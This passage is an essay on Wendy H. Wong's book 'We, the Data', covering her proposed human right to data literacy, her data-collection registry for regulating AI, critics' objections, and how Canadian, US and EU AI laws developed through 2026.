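Many people have to act together to make effective demands on a company. Someone who gives up their phone alone loses a great deal, while the missing data barely affects the company. Poon adds that opting out is hardly possible when even a restaurant menu may require a phone. Political scientists call the difficulty of getting people to act together a collective action problem. Everyone might gain from a change, but organising takes money and time and can have social drawbacks, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Organising is easier in groups small enough for members to feel that their effort counts, but datafication affects billions of people.

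NGOs have often dealt with this problem by taking on the work of organising and giving their supporters a common demand. Those supporters knew what cause they shared, but algorithms sort people into groups that they did not choose and usually know nothing about. For instance, a lender's software might treat people who shop late at night and often change address as a bad risk. These people would share a grievance but have no name for their group and no way to find one another. Wong asks how people in that position can act politically at all.

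Her point applies to some harms more than others. Tenants at least know that they lost a flat when a screening company marks them down, and a lawyer or tenants' union can bring them together. Someone who never saw a job advertisement because an algorithm showed it to other people may not know that anything happened. In such cases an outsider has to discover the group before its members can organise. People can learn what they have in common from reporting such as the journalist Kashmir Hill's work on Clearview AI and other facial recognition datasets, which Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute she had found useful.

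Wong's long-term answer is a human right to data literacy, as an extension of the existing right to education. People would not need to be experts, but they should be competent enough to understand how others make data, what choices go into the data and how those choices affect the output of a system such as ChatGPT. She wants schools to teach this, and points to Estonia as a leader. Because new curricula take time, she would also fund libraries to support data literacy, as they already support reading.

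It is doubtful that data literacy would shift much power. Claire Madeup, a former software developer, is probably the most data-literate person on her street, but on her own she can only switch off her doorbell. Data literacy could teach people that algorithms sort them into groups, but not which groups, because the companies hold that information. Amnesty's early members could take part with little more than the ability to read and write, but they relied on an office in London to send them prisoners' names.

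Wong partly anticipates this objection. She complains that discussions of digital literacy dwell on what individuals can do and neglect communities, governments and companies. She says "We don't stop at data literacy" and asks governments for better policies. On this reading, literacy prepares people to support an organisation or a law that could change what companies do. This defence is reasonable, but it means that data literacy, the right she argues for most fully, depends on other measures for much of its effect.

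The people who build the systems may also need some of this education. Elise Corbin, a computer science student who attended the book's launch, says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *A new generation reflects on data and human rights* that programmers should learn to ask whether their technologies really help people. Wong agrees, and wants computer scientists and engineers to take courses in the social sciences or humanities.

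### Prizes and reviews

*We, the Data* won the 2024 Balsillie Prize for Public Policy from a field of 58 books and was shortlisted for the Lionel Gelber Prize for books on international affairs. Poon, in the *British Columbia Review*, found it accessible, persuasive and "a genuine pleasure to read". Her one reservation was that widespread data literacy is a lofty goal when people's attention spans are so short.

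The New Rambler Review's *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights* discusses Wong's proposal alongside the legal scholar Nita Farahany's call for a right to "cognitive liberty" in response to technologies that read or alter brain activity. The essay also discusses whether human rights are the right way to approach such problems, given how many academics have turned against human rights.

Al Akbar (2026), in *Kolonisasi Kewargaan Digital* ("The Colonisation of Digital Citizenship"), presses that question hardest. A political scientist at Universitas Diponegoro in Indonesia, he credits Wong with putting people back at the centre of the debate about data. But he thinks she assumes that the language of human rights is adequate, and he argues that individual rights often fail to capture the collective side of digital power. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he argues that the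 logic of administration and markets is taking over parts of life that people used to shape by talking to one another. In his account, states and companies come to treat citizens as profiles and scores, and citizens become less able to take part in democratic decisions.

Wong is less individualistic than Al Akbar's criticism suggests. Community is one of her four values, and she insists that data are collective. The criticism applies better to her remedy, since a right to literacy belongs to each person separately and does not give citizens a place to make decisions together.

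He also objects that stickiness describes how data stay attached to people but does not explain why the attachment matters so much morally. He proposes treating data as an extension of a person's lived experience, following Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people experience the world through their bodies. A record of someone's sleep or movements would then be part of their life as well as information about it. This would give Wong the moral foundation that co-creation does not provide, but it may apply too broadly. A census return or a doctor's notes would also be extensions of the person, and Wong accepts that societies need to know some things about their members.

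## Regulating data collection to make AI safe

*We, the Data* largely leaves open who should decide what companies may record about people. In a May 2024 essay for The Conversation, Wong argued that governments should decide, and that this would also help make AI safe.

Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had just announced $2.4 billion for AI, part of it for an AI Safety Institute, and Wong asked what AI safety meant. She breaks AI into algorithms, computing power and data. Algorithms and computing power improve much faster than governments can write rules for them, but governments have long experience with data. They run statistics bureaus and know that the choice of categories matters. When the United States changed the race and ethnicity categories in its census, for example, the change affected how officials draw electoral districts. Governments also know how to restrict access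 to data, as Canada and the United States do with individual census responses. Wong therefore wants them to regulate the data that goes into AI systems.

Most AI laws regulate the outputs of AI systems. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses outright, but Wong points out that companies can still collect the data behind a banned system and may already hold it. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University similarly complained that American policymakers did not treat data governance as a way to regulate AI, even though developers depend on huge datasets.

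In October 2023 Wong had gone further, saying that "if we regulate data, we're effectively regulating algorithms". The idea has practical appeal because an official can judge whether a company needs photographs of schoolchildren without understanding the model it wants to train. The claim holds best for systems that depend on one kind of data, such as face recognition, which can't be built without images of faces. It is weaker where the same data can serve very different purposes, as when hospital records train one model to spot infections and another to price insurance. By 2024 Wong had softened the claim, writing that algorithms need regulating as well and calling the existing laws incomplete rather than wrong.

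### How a registry would work

Wong's main proposal is a registry, either national or global. A company that wanted to collect potentially sensitive data about people would have to explain why it needed the data. The registry could refuse, or approve the request for a limited time or purpose. Regulators could then look for unapproved data collection and punish the companies responsible. Wong wants the process to be onerous, so that companies consider whether some data are worth the paperwork.

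For example, an invented company, Larkbus, sells planning software to city bus operators. It applies to film passengers on every bus for a year to train a model that predicts crowding, with face recognition to pick out regular riders. When the registry's staff ask why it needs faces, Larkbus concedes that head counts would be enough and that it had hoped to use the faces for advertising. The staff approve video from forty buses for six months, for predicting crowding only, on condition that Larkbus blurs the faces and deletes the footage after two days. Larkbus must apply again if it later wants to sell journey records to an insurer, and it pays a fine if inspectors find that it sold them without approval.

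Limiting the purposes for which data can be used would make it less sticky, because a record made for one reason could not lawfully be used for another. But the bus operator could still cut services in poor districts using the head counts that the registry approved, so somebody would have to regulate those cuts separately.

Wong told The Creative Process that before she interviews anyone for her research, her university makes her explain how she will obtain consent, how people can withdraw and what could happen to them if the data got out. The registry would put companies through similar scrutiny.

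She also wants stronger cross-border enforcement of existing data minimisation rules, which require an organisation to collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. Where those rules are ambiguous, she would let regulators cite human rights as grounds for refusing. The restriction is meant for data about people. She told The Creative Process that she probably would not follow a minimisation model in climate science, because more data help researchers understand what is happening.

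Finally, she wants governments to encourage AI that needs less data. Young children learn to generalise from far fewer words than a large language model does, so a different training method might let machines do the same. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) offers some support by arguing that bigger models are not always better and that training data are not interchangeable.

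### What a registry would struggle to reach

Governments have tried similar rules before. From 1973 Sweden required a permit for computerised registers of personal data, but it cut the system back as computers spread. The EU later made organisations notify regulators of their data processing, then abolished this general duty in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to the GDPR's preamble, notification had created costs without always protecting people better. Companies must now assess high-risk processing themselves and consult the regulator if the risk remains high.

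Wong's registry would avoid some of this trouble by covering only sensitive data. But she also argues in her book that dull records become revealing once somebody links them, which makes it hard to decide what counts as sensitive. A registry limited to faces and medical records would miss much of what worries her, but adding records such as bus journeys and typing errors would bring in more applications than it could process.

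Data that companies already hold are another difficulty. A registry that covered only newly collected data would favour the companies that had collected most before it opened, and large firms can also most easily afford the paperwork. Regulators have a remedy for some old data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models developed with its users' photographs. That is about as close as regulators have come to regulating an algorithm through its data. The order worked because the company knew which photographs it had used for which models, and a registry would at least create such records from now on.

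The scheme is hard to apply to public text. To train a large language model, a developer copies large numbers of books, news articles and forum posts that people wrote for other readers. The developer could declare the copying but could not state a narrow purpose, because people use a general model for almost anything. A regulator would therefore have to approve most later uses or refuse the model altogether. Synthetic data, which a computer generates, may describe no real person, but the system that generated them may have learned from data about millions of real people. Wong does not say in her proposal whether a company would have to register synthetic data.

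Regulating foreign firms is less difficult than it may seem, at least for a government willing to go to court. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from public websites to build a face-recognition service. In 2021 British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to make its best efforts to stop collecting images of people in the province without consent and to delete those it had. In February 2026 the province's Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's attempt to overturn the ruling against it. However, this process took more than four years for one company, and the court victory does not prove that Clearview has deleted the images.

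A global registry would require governments to agree on what counts as a good reason for collecting data. China already has a personal information law that resembles the GDPR on paper, but Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, observes that it is subordinate to "national security" and "social stability", which in practice means Communist Party control. A Chinese company could give public security as its reason for collecting faces, and the government might well accept it. The Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* also proposes global registries, including one for the provenance of data, code and models. Governments could agree on these more easily, because they would record what developers had done rather than limit what companies may do, as Wong's would.

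### Algorithmic progress and extreme risk

Wong's case for regulating data first depends on data being easier to govern than the other components. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This supports her view that algorithms advance faster than governments can keep up with.

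Kaplan's figures also show that a rule based on computing power can quickly become outdated. The US executive order of October 2023 introduced reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which Lawfare noted at the time was more than any existing model had used. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, so the threshold would have missed them. Computing power does have advantages for a regulator, since chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

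A limit on data might not last any longer. If better algorithms extract more from the same data, developers can do more within the limit each year. The less data-hungry models that Wong supports would speed this up. They are good for people who would rather not be recorded, but they make limits on data less effective at controlling what AI can do. Kaplan's account does not show that data have stopped mattering, though, because researchers often count better training data as part of algorithmic progress.

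How much this weakens the proposal depends on the danger it is meant to prevent, which is mainly harm to the people whose data companies collect. In UBC Okanagan News, Wong describes companies building profiles and using them to "steer us toward particular outcomes", which she sees as a threat to autonomy, dignity and equality. If companies kept fewer records, these profiles would be less detailed, however good the algorithms became.

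Highly capable systems pose other dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, that it considered too destabilising for cybersecurity to release publicly. A model can learn to break into computers from software code and practice on test systems, neither of which has to contain personal data, so a registry of such data would hardly have affected Mythos. A registry might do more to limit manipulation by AI, since a system with less information about people should be less able to manipulate them. Developers can also remove dangerous material, such as instructions for making pathogens, from training data, which is a way to regulate AI through data but has little to do with the rights of the people recorded.

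Wong does not appear to have published a sustained argument about extreme risks from AI. Her most direct remarks are in the interview with The Creative Process, which seems to date from late 2023. Asked what to do about the prospect of superintelligence within a decade, she replied that people are data stakeholders and that companies should have incentives to minimise data. She did not explain how this would restrain a superintelligent system. Later in the interview she said she preferred to "live now and not in this projected future" of "killer robots". She mentioned warnings of humanity's destruction in one sentence of a 2026 op-ed, without saying whether she believed them.

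That September, UBC News included Wendy H. Wong in a list of AI safety experts, published after a former Anthropic employee claimed that AI's creators believe it could threaten all human lives by the end of the decade. The list does not give her view of the claim. Her website includes "Don't Forget That There Are People in the Data", her 2025 reply in the journal *Critical AI* to Samuel Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

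### What became of the laws she discussed

Of the measures Wong discussed in 2024, only the EU's is still in force. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never became law because its bill, which also contained a new private-sector privacy law, lapsed when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. Brandusescu and Sieber (2025), in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, blame missed opportunities for the delay that kept the bill from passing, and note how closely the government had tied it to economic development. Canada still has no comprehensive AI law, according to Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* reports that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, has said he wants to stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation".

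The Canadian government's summary of its public consultation, published in February 2026, listed coherent, risk-based regulation among the priorities, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The national AI strategy followed on 4 June, and Wong criticized it in an op-ed in The Source, *Canada’s AI strategy reads like old news* (2026). By her count, about $2.1 billion of its $2.3 billion would go to building and spreading AI. The items she lists for protecting and empowering Canadians total $180 million, including $50 million for AI safety research.

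She was most struck that the strategy calls data about Canadians a "strategic national asset" but says very little about how the government will look after them. This complicates her own proposal. In 2024 she argued for putting governments in charge of collection partly because they have experience with data, but a government that regards its citizens' data as an asset has a motive to approve more collection. A registry would probably need to be independent of ministers, as privacy commissioners are, but Wong does not discuss this in her essay.

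When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked the October 2023 executive order on AI. Wong had criticised the order for not making clear how much data about human activity goes into AI, but it had treated data as part of the problem. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a wider pattern in which policymakers dismantle safety oversight because they fear losing a race to other countries. American policy shifted a little after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, members of the administration began to say that some regulation might be prudent, and a new executive order followed. They were worried about what a model could do, which is not the part of AI that Wong thinks governments are best placed to regulate.

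The EU has kept its AI Act but delayed parts of it. The bans on what Wong called "humanity's worst nightmares" began to apply in February 2025. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's report that month, *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Act also requires those providers to publish a summary of their training data. This is the closest the Act comes to Wong's registry, although providers describe the data they have used and do not ask permission to collect it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that,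 on a narrow reading of the Act, serious incidents could go unreported.

### From data to the companies that hold them

At UBC Okanagan, Wong co-leads the Digital Transparency Research Excellence Cluster, which brings together researchers in fields including computer science, nursing and philosophy. In April 2025 it held a workshop with the University of Exeter on preparing people for an AI future. According to the cluster's *AI Literacy Workshop*, the aim was to work out how researchers from different disciplines could together improve the public's understanding of AI. Computer scientists, governance scholars and staff from two school districts took part. The workshop had more to do with the argument for data literacy in *We, the Data* than with the argument for a registry. In May 2026 the cluster hosted a public talk on misinformation, according to its *In the Community*.

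Wong's commentary has increasingly focused on technology companies. In April 2025 she wrote in the *Globe and Mail* about the lessons of Signal and 23andMe for people's data. That autumn she gave talks titled "What kind of governor is Big Tech?", and in January 2026 she called in the same newspaper for holding technology companies accountable for "governing our lives". Her next book, *Mirrored States: How We Should Govern Big Tech*, is due from Penguin Canada in 2027. The Digital Transparency Research Cluster reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation is supporting the book's research and writing.

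She has also returned to the question of who should regulate. In an article for *Ethics and International Affairs*, Wong and David Lake, who chaired her dissertation committee, observe that people agree AI should be regulated but disagree on how. They consider both industry self-regulation, which technology companies favour, and regulation by states.

According to CDSN, Wong discussed on the *Battle Rhythm* podcast of 21 October 2026 how countries could cooperate to give technology companies incentives to behave responsibly, as well as punish them after they break trust or the law. In the 2024 essay, companies mainly faced paperwork and penalties. Incentives, such as faster decisions for companies with a clean record, could make a registry easier to run. But they would have to be worth more to a company than the data it gave up, and that data could be very valuable to a business that depends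 on advertising.
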